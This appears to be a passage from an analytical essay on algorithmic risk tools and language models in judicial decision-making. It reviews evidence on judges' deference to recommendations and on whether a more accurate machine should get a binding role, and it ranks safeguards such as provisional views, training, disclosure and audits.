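Like an agreement rate, an override rate is a poor measure of influence without a comparison. The Dane County judge's decisions differed from 24% of the recommendations the judge saw and 30% of those that were hidden.

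A judge who rejects a recommendation may still shift her decision toward it. She might release a man as she had planned, but require drug testing because his score was high. The Dane County analysis would have missed this because it counted only whether the judge imposed cash bail, not the amount or any other conditions.

A better test of independence is whether judges depart from a recommendation when the file contains something important that the tool left out. The best judges in Angelova and colleagues' study appear to have done this. Most of the other judges also used information that the tool lacked, but doing so made their decisions worse.

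### Small average effects

The broadest evidence comes from Viljoen and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that it found introducing risk assessment tools was associated with lower odds of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63, where 1 means no difference) and of reoffending (0.85).

The first of these reductions would be substantial if the tools had caused it, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call them small. If courts locked up 50% of defendants without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 would mean they locked up about 39% with one. A reoffending rate of 30% would fall to about 27%.

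The main problem is the quality of the studies. Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half had a serious risk of bias, and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. One plausible source of bias is that a county may introduce a risk tool as part of a wider effort to reduce its jail population, in which case incarceration would fall even if judges never looked at the scores. Stevenson and Doleac, who could compare covered and uncovered defendants in Virginia, found no such fall for nonviolent offenders.

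Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research as a whole that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that lawyers should be less afraid of automation bias given the lack of evidence of over-reliance. I think the first conclusion fairly describes average outcomes, but the evidence for the second is weaker.

A tool can considerably influence individual cases without changing average outcomes. Virginia's tool left total incarceration unchanged but substantially altered sentences near the cutoff. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that Kentucky's recommendations also had a large effect on borderline bail decisions. Both effects are large enough to matter, though neither proves that judges relied on the tools too much.

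Reliance can also vary over time. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and rates of missed court dates and new arrests changed little. An average over several years would understate how often these judges followed such recommendations in the weeks before the vote.

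The evidence also comes from only a few places, nearly all American, and from fairly simple tools. Stevenson and Doleac tried to build a better predictor than Virginia's, but even under ideal conditions theirs explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. If judges gradually noticed how poorly the scores predicted reoffending, they were right to use the scores less. They might respond quite differently to a tool that was more accurate, or merely seemed to be.

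No comparable field evidence exists on how judges respond to language models. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked Llama 3, an openly available model, to choose between cash bail and a signature bond using the same facts as the risk tool. Like the tool, Llama 3 would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. But the judge never saw the model's answers, so the experiment can't show whether its written reasons would have persuaded the judge.

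Researchers could repeat the Dane County trial with a language model, giving a judge its analysis in a random half of cases. They could measure whether the analysis changed her decisions without knowing the right answers. For bail, they could also use the method described above to check whether the changes were improvements. They could not check this for disputes about whether a witness was lying, because the truth seldom comes out later.

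## Whether a more accurate machine should have more than a supplementary role

Angelova and colleagues found that about 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm they were free to override. A court might therefore ask why the algorithm should only advise. The case for giving it more power has three premises:

1. Judges make systematic mistakes.
2. On some well-defined questions, a machine makes fewer.
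3. Judges who are free to override the machine lose part of the improvement.

If all three hold, the recommendation should sometimes bind the judge, or at least stand as a presumption unless she can give a specific reason to depart from it.

If the answers are yes or no and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding the tool helps only if the judge is right in more than half of the cases where she overrides it. A good judge can fail this test. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the judge working alone was right 70 times, but she was right in only 10 of the 25 cases where she and the tool disagreed.

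### New York's bail judges

The best-known evidence for the argument comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017). They trained an algorithm on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, using information that judges had at the bail hearing, such as the charge and criminal record. They excluded race, ethnicity and gender. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the algorithm predicted that.

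In their simulation, letting the algorithm choose whom to detain would have reduced missed court dates by 24.7% with the same number of people detained, or allowed the city to detain 42% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. The first figure refers to failures to appear, as the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* makes clear, although writers often quote it as a fall in crime. The digest puts the fall in other types of crime at 11.1%.

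Since nobody could observe how detained defendants would have behaved, Kleinberg and colleagues relied partly on comparing lenient and strict judges who heard similar mixes of cases. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers know how the lenient judges' 90 behaved, and can remove the ten for whom the algorithm predicted the highest risk. If fewer of the remaining 80 missed court than of the strict judges' 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judges.

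This comparison can't show how people whom even lenient judges detained would behave if released, and the 42% estimate depends on such people. The researchers had to assume that they would behave much like released defendants with similar records. If judges detained some of them because of warning signs missing from the data, the true gain would be smaller.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. They concluded that judges seem to respond to "noise" as if it were signal. A defendant's manner in court, for example, might sway a judge but reveal little about whether the defendant will return.

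A judge might still have good reasons to disagree with the algorithm if she cares about something besides missed court dates or knows something that isn't in the data. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a statistical test that partly accounts for both. Suppose a judge is more lenient toward young defendants. Among the young, she should still release those she thinks least likely to miss court. If 40% of the high-risk young people she releases miss court, while at most 25% of the low-risk young people she detains would have missed it, neither her leniency nor any private information that helps her predict can explain her choices.

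*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied the test to the city's 25 busiest judges. At least 20% of them failed. Their largest mistakes all involved defendants at the low or high end of predicted risk, whom they treated too much alike. Every judge passed for defendants in the middle of the range. Passing doesn't prove that a judge predicted well, because the test catches only clear inconsistencies. At least 64% of the judges failed when new arrests were counted as well as missed court dates, but that version is less fair to them because the law required them to consider only court attendance.

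The test also depends on an assumption about what judges care about. Suppose a judge releases some single parents who have often missed court dates because detention would harm their children. If the data omit family circumstances, the test could count this deliberate choice as a prediction mistake.

Replacing judges with an automatic rule did not always help, even for the judges who failed. The result depended on how bad the researchers assumed a needless detention to be. When they set that harm between 0.3 and 0.8 on their scale, the rule's worst plausible result was no better than these judges' results, and sometimes worse. The data also predate New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed when judges can set bail.

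Still, judges do seem to make systematic mistakes, and those mistakes do not affect everyone equally. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimated how white and Black defendants in New York City would behave if released, and attributed two-thirds of the gap in their release rates to the disparate impact of judges' decisions. Letting judges freely override recommendations can preserve such a gap. According to Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention*, judges are more likely to ignore a recommendation to release a defendant if the defendant is Black.

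### Facts that a formula lacks

An algorithm that researchers built for a simulation may be much better than the tool a court has. *Psychological AI* cites research finding that COMPAS predicted no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. In Dane County, always following the court's tool would have led to more needless cash bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results of comparisons between human and machine predictions as mixed overall. A court would therefore need evidence about its own tool and judges before making any recommendation binding.

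Defenders of judicial discretion often point out that judges know facts the tool lacks. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually direct evidence of what those facts are. It covers 22,361 bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, in which magistrates chose between a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, and a secured bond, which does. The researchers looked for short decision trees, sequences of yes-or-no questions about things like age and past warrants, that would reproduce each magistrate's decisions.

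The researchers first removed about 18% of the cases, which none of the best simple decision trees could predict. In the remaining cases, a tree at most five questions deep reproduced at least 85% of the decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. This result overstates how well simple rules predict the magistrates' decisions, because it excludes the cases where the trees failed. A tree that reproduces 85% of the decisions in the remaining 82% of cases accounts for about 70% of the total.

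The researchers read the records of 100 of the removed cases, and every one involved an error on a form, information from outside the county, or a detail the database did not record. One defendant said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. Two family assaults looked alike in the data, but the defendant in the less violent case got a personal bond and the other did not. The researchers call such cases noise, which makes sense if the aim is to model magistrates. But a binding formula would have ignored the first defendant's explanation and treated the two assaults alike.

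The study also gives reasons to distrust discretion. A tree that fitted one magistrate's decisions often failed badly on another's. Similar cases had the same outcome 76% of the time when one magistrate decided both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. The 55% figure is hard to interpret. Two cases picked at random would match about 71% of the time, because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases. The lower figure may partly reflect how the researchers sampled the cases. But the differences between the trees suggest that a defendant's chances depend considerably on who hears the case, and a single formula would remove that source of luck. The study did not examine what released defendants went on to do, so it does not show whether a formula would release the right people.

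### Whether following the law is enough

Legal reasoning seldom has as clear a test as bail, so researchers have compared what moves judges and language models.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Federal judges had already decided the same appeal in an experiment that Spamann and Kloehn (2016) reported in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. The 31 judges showed the opposite pattern, while students resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various prompts but could not make the model behave more like the judges.

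Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes the researchers' view that the judges' apparent weakness "is actually a strength", because a judge can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. The researchers also argued that GPT-4o must be the worse judge, since it decided like students and nobody thinks students are better judges than professionals. But professionals can be better at most of their work and still be wrong to let sympathy affect an appeal. If two defendants have the same legal argument and only the more likable one wins, the other has good reason to complain.

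A follow-up tested newer models, including GPT-5, on a car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no effect of sympathy. A 2021 version of the paper also reported that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that the models made no mistakes in applying the rules about which state's law governed the case.

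A "mistake" here meant a departure from the law. Under a flexible standard, a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using discretion the law gives her. That defense is much weaker when the law sets a fixed cap on damages. Awarding full compensation despite the cap makes the defendant pay more than the law allows, even though it may seem humane. The judges also showed no general tendency to favor the more sympathetic party, which makes it harder to explain their departures as a response to the people in front of them.

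Language models did much worse on an older test. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that on a qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, models' factual answers were right 72% of the time on average, but their legal reasoning was right less than 40% of the time. Current models are much stronger, so these scores are out of date. The two tests' results also differ because choosing which of a few rules applies is easier than producing a complete judgment.

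### The better advocate

A judge must also respond to the parties' arguments without simply rewarding the better arguer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how well language models do this. They used 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which appeal judges had disagreed. Four models of varying ability wrote arguments for each side, and 20 models or model settings acted as judge.

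Each advocate model argued at random for either side, so if only the merits mattered, each should have won about half the time. The researchers measured persuadability as

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, *p* is 0.25. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on which model was judging. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time.

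It is fair for a better advocate to have some advantage, because that advocate may notice a point that the other side missed. Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, which should have narrowed the gap if the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed good points. The summary made little difference for most of the judging models, which suggests that presentation mattered too.

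Human judges presumably favor better advocates too, or clients would not pay so much for them. The results therefore don't show that language models are worse than judges in this respect. A low score is also not always a good sign. PILA's *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be “Talked Into” Verdicts* explains that some small models seemed hard to persuade only because they were bad at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

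If the model's output were binding, a company that knew which model would decide its case could try a thousand versions of its brief on that model and file the one that won most often, even though its opponent might be a tenant with no lawyer. Nobody can test briefs on a human judge this way. A judge who treats the model's output as advice can at least notice when the winning brief avoids the main issue.

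### A human who answers for the decision

Some people would reject a binding recommendation however accurate it was, because they think the state owes them a decision by a person who can answer for it. Courts' insistence that judges decide cases personally reflects this idea. Posner applies it even to the closest cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

Being able to argue with the decision-maker is valuable, but judges are less accountable than that ability implies. Appeal courts defer to their findings of fact, and the law generally protects them from lawsuits over their rulings. An AI system's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but in the same lecture Posner described a similar gap between how judges justify their decisions and how they make them. One advantage of a public formula is that anyone can see which factors it uses and campaign to change it.

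Mistakes also wrong the people they affect, and a man who spends a month in jail for no benefit can take little comfort from the fact that a human put him there. Rambachan and Ludwig's New York sample included about 159,000 cases in which judges detained the defendant. If the 42% reduction in detentions that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated were possible in that group, judges could have avoided about 67,000 of those detentions without lowering court attendance.

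The simulation may overstate the number, but even a quarter of it would be a lot to accept for the sake of having a human make every first decision. The man most needs a human who can correct the decision, for example if he shows that the record of his missed court date is wrong. Manchanda and colleagues make the same point in defending human oversight. A presumption could preserve that safeguard while giving the judge less freedom than she has now. She could depart from the recommendation because of an error in the data or an important fact that the tool left out, but not because of a general feeling about the defendant.

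### Questions a recommendation might settle

Whether a recommendation should have this much force depends on the question. The best candidates are those where someone can check the machine's answers against something other than a judge's opinion:

| Question | How anyone could check the answer | Most power the machine could reasonably have |
|---|---|---|
| Will this defendant miss court? | Follow up people whom courts release | A presumption, at least in favor of release |
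| Did the appeal arrive before the deadline? | Apply the rule by hand | A binding answer, with human correction of errors |
| Was a driver's conduct reasonable? | Compare it with expert opinions, which may conflict | Advice |
| Is this witness lying? | Seldom possible in real cases | Advice, if tests show that it has any value |
| How much punishment does this crime deserve? | No later event would settle it | Advice about past sentences |

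Deciding guilt involves several of these questions. A machine might be good at matching fingerprints, but the verdict could still depend on whether a witness is honest and whether the remaining doubt is reasonable. Even great accuracy on the fingerprints would not justify making the machine's answer on guilt binding.

Private arbitration may be a better place than the courts to try binding AI answers to harder questions, because the parties can choose it. In his lecture, Posner mentioned an AI arbitration system developed by the American Arbitration Association, which is meant to deliver faster and much cheaper decisions. Two companies with a small contract dispute might sensibly accept a few more mistakes to get an answer within days. This argument is much weaker if a consumer agreed to arbitration only through a clause in a phone contract.

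In bail cases, it also matters whether the tool recommends detention or release. A presumption in favor of detention would require a defendant to disprove a prediction about himself, which conflicts with the state's usual burden to justify detaining him. A presumption in favor of release would keep that burden on the state. Other people could be harmed if the tool missed something such as a threat to a victim, so the prosecution would need a chance to present that evidence.

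Harris County already has a binding rule of this kind, without AI. Under a 2019 court settlement, people charged with most misdemeanors are released promptly, with no discretion for the magistrate, and only certain more serious cases go to an individual hearing. A risk tool could extend this approach to the people with the lowest predicted risk. Rambachan and Ludwig found that they are one of the two groups in which New York judges make their largest mistakes.

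## Whether safeguards keep the judge's assessment independent

The argument for admitting an AI recommendation as advice depends on the judge assessing the other evidence for herself. Courts and legislators have proposed several safeguards to help her do so. Researchers have tested some of them, but rarely on judges.

### Written warnings

*How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) notes that the *Loomis* ruling, with its written cautions about COMPAS scores, binds every lower court in Wisconsin.

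*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the cautions on 878 Americans with jury experience. Participants considered 50 real defendants whose later behavior the researchers knew, and received a machine's prediction about each. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. The warnings also did not make participants better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Rewriting the warnings in plain language or adding that the machine's predictions were not very accurate made essentially no difference.

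A warning can change someone's estimate of risk without changing the decision. Someone who would refuse bail at any risk above 50% will still refuse it if a warning lowers her estimate from 70% to 62%.

The researchers then tried a much stronger version, with graphic warnings, feedback after each case and rewards for correct answers. Participants followed the advice less, but mainly when it was closer to the truth. One likely reason is that a general warning doesn't identify which scores are wrong. It can lower a judge's trust in COMPAS without helping her notice that a particular defendant's score includes someone else's conviction.

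Judges might respond to warnings differently from laypeople. They have more experience, but they also see the same warning in report after report and may stop reading it. Warnings take almost no effort to include, so keeping them does little harm unless a court treats them as a reason to skip better safeguards.

### Training

A course can go further than a warning by showing judges which tasks to give a tool and how to check its answers. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested such a course in a randomized trial with 1,559 Pakistani trial judges. The tool was JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes and cites the passages it finds so judges can read them.

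The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures, plus exercises in using JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting. It repeatedly warned judges about invented citations and had them practice checking sources. The other two groups took a general course on technology and law. The trial produced large differences in use:

| Group | Judges | Average logins | Average prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
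| JudgeGPT and targeted course | 1,197 | about 56 | about 212 |
| JudgeGPT and general course | 180 | about 10 | about 25 |
| General course only | 182 | no access | no access |

The targeted course also led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving and summarizing text and less for open-ended legal questions, where it is more likely to invent something and its answers are harder to check. This is good evidence that training can move judges toward safer uses.

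The targeted course may still have increased the total amount of judging that judges handed over to JudgeGPT. About a fifth of all prompts asked it to do substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input from the judge. Judges who took the targeted course wrote nearly all the prompts, so they probably averaged about 40 of these substantive requests each. Judges who took the general course averaged only about 25 prompts of any kind.

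Training can also encourage deference. Dutch probation officers' training on OxRec included the podcast that compared their judgment to a coin toss. According to a review cited in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify a system's output.

### What cases resolved and appeals can show

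Mehmood and colleagues also estimated that a district where about 20% of judges had JudgeGPT and the targeted course resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% more than the average district. The court records did not identify individual judges, so the researchers compared changes in districts with more and fewer trained judges. Because they counted only judges trained in spring 2024, before the other two groups started, they can't tell how much of the increase came from the chatbot and how much from the course.

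The estimate also seems too large. If the trained fifth of judges produced the whole increase, each would have resolved about 30% more cases, or about 35 more a month, since the average judge in the trial decided 115. But judges who took the targeted course sent only about five prompts a week over the first 40 weeks, so each prompt would have had to produce more than one extra decision. Judges volunteered for the program, and districts with more volunteers may have been improving for other reasons, although the researchers found little sign of this in earlier years.

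Appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases for each 20-point increase in the share of trained judges. The drop is less than 1% of the usual rate and did not hold under the strictest statistical corrections. It offers some reassurance that the extra decisions were not obviously careless.

But appeal rates are a poor measure of deference. Suppose one judge reads the file, decides the case and asks JudgeGPT to improve her prose, while another asks JudgeGPT who should win and signs the answer. If their rulings look equally sound, the losing parties will probably appeal equally often. A losing party may not know that the judge used AI, or may lack the money to appeal. A better-written ruling could also discourage an appeal even if the ruling is wrong.

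The researchers expect it will be several years before they can usefully measure how often higher courts reverse these decisions. Reversals would be better evidence of mistakes, but they would not show when a judge had copied a correct answer.

The trial's measure of writing quality has a similar limit, because neither the GPT model that compared the rulings nor the lawyers who also assessed them could tell whether a judge had reached the decision herself. The model compared rulings that judges had written before and after the program. It rated the later ruling higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges given the targeted course, against 42% for judges without JudgeGPT. Two Pakistani lawyers' combined assessment agreed with the model about 71% of the time, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. The model could therefore recognize a better ruling reasonably well, though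 it may also have favored prose from a closely related system.

### A provisional view first

Having the judge record a provisional view protects independence more directly, because she has to assess the evidence before any recommendation can influence her. She can also compare the record with her final decision. If she wrote "release, mainly because he attended every hearing last year" and then detained the man after seeing a high score, she would at least have to notice that she had changed her mind.

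The evidence is mixed. Green and Chen got their best results from people who made a prediction before seeing the tool's estimate. But Agudo and colleagues found that people who had judged first often gave up correct answers when the AI contradicted them.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used a different task to test whether the timing of an algorithm's advice matters. Participants watched videos of contestants on the TV show *Golden Balls* talking before the contestants chose whether to cooperate with or betray each other, and tried to predict those choices. An algorithm flagged videos in which cooperation or betrayal was especially likely. Participants relied on the flags significantly more when they saw them before the video than after it.

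This supports forming a view first if the aim is independence. But the algorithm predicted the contestants' choices significantly better than people did, so those who relied on it less gave up some of its benefit. A judge would face the same trade-off with a good risk tool. If the tool is poor, or she knows important facts that it lacks, ignoring it more often will do less harm.

The court's software could hide the score until the judge enters her own view. A timestamp on that entry would provide the evidence missing from the Colombian case, where the printed chat could not prove that the judge had decided first. The entry might take a minute in a bail case, but in a long civil dispute the judge would have to read the file before seeing an AI summary, which would eliminate much of the intended time savings.

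### Reasons for following as well as departing

Some agencies require officials to explain themselves only when they reject a recommendation. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* gives the example of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff use an algorithm to help choose which reports to investigate. Overriding the algorithm there requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval.

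A rule that requires judges to explain only their disagreements with the tool makes following its recommendation easier than rejecting it. Suppose a judge hears 30 bail cases in a day, disagrees with the tool in six, and needs ten minutes to explain each disagreement. She can save an hour by following the tool every time. If she instead had to write for two minutes in every case, she would spend the same hour on explanations, but agreeing with the tool would save her no time.

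The judge's reasons would be most useful if they referred to facts in the file. A reason such as "he missed court in March and June" lets the defense lawyer show that the defendant was in the hospital in June, while "I agree with the high score" adds nothing. Requiring the judge to name one important fact that the tool did not consider would also encourage her to look for one.

Reasons are still weak evidence of what influenced a judge's decision, as *Malenchik* and *Loomis* showed, and even weaker if a language model can write them. Some of the Pakistani judges' prompts asked JudgeGPT to produce the reasoning. A judge who did this for every ruling could satisfy the rule without thinking about any case.

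The machine's own explanation is no substitute either. The same article cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In 2022, the article said researchers still needed to evaluate several measures, including a requirement to justify overrides. None of the studies described here tested whether judges become more independent when they must give reasons both for following a recommendation and for overriding it.

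### Disclosure to the parties

Disclosure gives someone other than the judge a chance to catch a mistake. The redrafted Rule 707 would require a party offering AI evidence to give notice, but it would not cover a judge's own use of a chatbot.

Guidance on judges' own use of AI differs on who is responsible for safeguards. The Council of Europe body's December 2025 guidelines would let parties find out which parts of a ruling involved AI assistance. According to Mehmood and colleagues, a 2025 report to the UN General Assembly stresses that AI should remain under judicial responsibility and that judges need AI training. Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges using JudgeGPT to verify its references and preserve human oversight. Judges should take these steps, but a judge who has missed a mistake may not know that she needs help finding it, and the losing party's lawyer has a much stronger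 incentive to look for it.

The timing and detail of disclosure matter. A sentence at the end of the judgment saying that the judge used AI gives the parties little they can challenge. If they see the chatbot's summary before the hearing, a lawyer can point out that it omits the only witness who saw the accident. A litigant without a lawyer may be unable to do this. Disclosure can also fail even when experts could check the material, as happened with OxRec's public formula.

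Disclosure would also give losing parties another issue to argue about, which might discourage judges from using helpful tools or admitting they used them. The studies discussed here do not measure whether disclosure makes judges defer less.

### Auditing overrides

An audit could examine many decisions to find out when judges follow a tool and whether they are right to do so. It should include recommendations that judges accepted, because reviewing only overrides would give a nervous judge another reason to agree with the tool.

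Angelova and colleagues show that such an audit can detect bad overrides across a court, though it may not rate individual judges reliably. A court could measure deference more directly by hiding the recommendation in randomly selected cases, as the Dane County trial did. That trial needed nearly 1,900 cases to detect a modest change in one judge's agreement with the tool, so a small court might have to wait years for a useful result.

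Publishing audit results for the whole court would put less pressure on individual judges than sending each judge's figures to a supervisor. A judge who expects her rate of agreement with the tool to affect her promotion may focus on keeping that rate acceptable instead of thinking about the cases. I expect audits to be useful mainly for deciding whether a court should keep a tool, since none of the studies described here shows that auditing judges makes them more independent.

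Courts should also audit the tool itself, because the people who use it every day may not notice errors like those in OxRec's code.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems that assist judges with facts and law as high-risk. The final decision "must remain a human-driven activity", according to *Recital 61*. A recital helps courts interpret the Act but does not create a separate duty.

Article 14 contains the main duty on human oversight, which requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the output, disregard or override it, and stay aware of automation bias. Judging by Engel and Grgić-Hlača's results, awareness alone may not achieve much. The ability to override a recommendation is essential, but most judges in the studies of risk tools already had it.

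An amendment postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for courts and several other areas, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also softened a general training duty. Organizations using AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Organizations using high-risk systems must still ensure that the people overseeing those systems are competent, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

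The Act somewhat encourages courts to let judges decide first. Under Article 6(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a system can avoid high-risk status if it only improves work a person has already completed. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* applies this exemption to software that compares a judge's draft with the case file and lists factual questions she has not addressed. The software qualifies only if it does not suggest answers or assess credibility. Software that drafts the judgment for her is high-risk.

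This distinction seems sensible. A judge given a list of unanswered questions has to go back to the evidence, but she may skip it if she is given a finished draft. Other examples are less convincing. The Commission treats software that builds chronologies as outside the high-risk category because it organizes evidence without evaluating it. But building a chronology involves choosing which events to include, and, as with Judge Rodriguez's searches for evidence, deciding first does not protect a judge from what the software left out.

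### Whether people can oversee algorithms

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people cannot reliably do what rules like these require. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green objects to all three approaches. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve the output. Giving that person real discretion may not help, because people often override algorithms in the wrong cases. Policies that require meaningful oversight don't define it, and the methods they suggest, such as explanations, have not reliably improved decisions.

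He thinks part of the problem is the task itself. Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions. Spotting them can be harder than making a prediction unaided.

Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes people too comfortable with bad tools and shifts the blame for mistakes. After a false facial-recognition match led to a man's arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, but he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators may deserve some blame, but they did not choose the software.

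The best reply is that a human can be useful without predicting better than the algorithm. A magistrate in Harris County understood without a better formula that a defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. Checking whether the facts are right and whether anything important is missing is much easier than guessing which of 100 correctly calculated scores will turn out wrong. Green himself cites an evaluation of Allegheny County's tool in which staff overrode many of its errors.

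Imperfect oversight can also be better than the alternatives. In Dane County, the judge avoided some needless cash bail by being free to reject the tool's advice. Green accepts that better procedures might help, and mentions asking for a preliminary decision as a promising example.

I think this reply justifies keeping a human in the process, but not assuming that the human will catch most errors. It also doesn't refute Green's main proposal, which is that an agency should publish its reasons for adopting an algorithm, including evidence that its form of human oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm. Under that approach, a court would have to test a safeguard before relying on it to justify a weak tool.

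### Review that only looks meaningful

Public reaction may give courts little incentive to run such tests. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants across two experiments to assess the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation.

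People generally regard decisions by machines as less fair than decisions by human judges. Adding a human reviewer, even one who did very little, removed this difference among white and conservative participants but only reduced it among Black liberals.

Chen and colleagues warn that this could lead to "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed system seem legitimate. A court could gain public acceptance by having a judge glance at each output and approve it, and having her read the file would add little to that acceptance. Public confidence is therefore not evidence that she properly reviewed the case. A court that discloses its use of AI should also disclose what the judge read and whether she reached a view before seeing the AI's output, since a statement that "a judge reviewed the result" may reassure people without good reason.

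### Ranking the safeguards

The table ranks the six safeguards by the strength of the evidence that they help a judge assess a case independently. A provisional view comes first because experiments have tested its effect on people's judgments, though it did not stop them from later accepting wrong advice. Training has the best trial on judges, but that trial measured how they used a chatbot, not whether they deferred to it. Warnings come last because the best experiment on them found that they did not help, whereas the evidence for reasons and disclosure is mostly missing.

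| Safeguard | Evidence on independence | Tested on judges in the studies discussed? |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional view first | Some benefit in experiments, but people still gave way to wrong advice | No |
| Training | Safer uses of a chatbot, but possibly more delegation overall | Yes, for use; no, for independence |
| Audits of decisions | Can reveal deference and bad overrides; effect on later decisions unknown | Yes, as a way to measure decisions; no, as a safeguard |
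| Reasons in both directions | A plausible way to remove the incentive to agree | No |
| Disclosure to the parties | Can expose errors; effect on deference unknown | No |
| Written warnings | No effect on bail decisions in ordinary form; a stronger version backfired | No |
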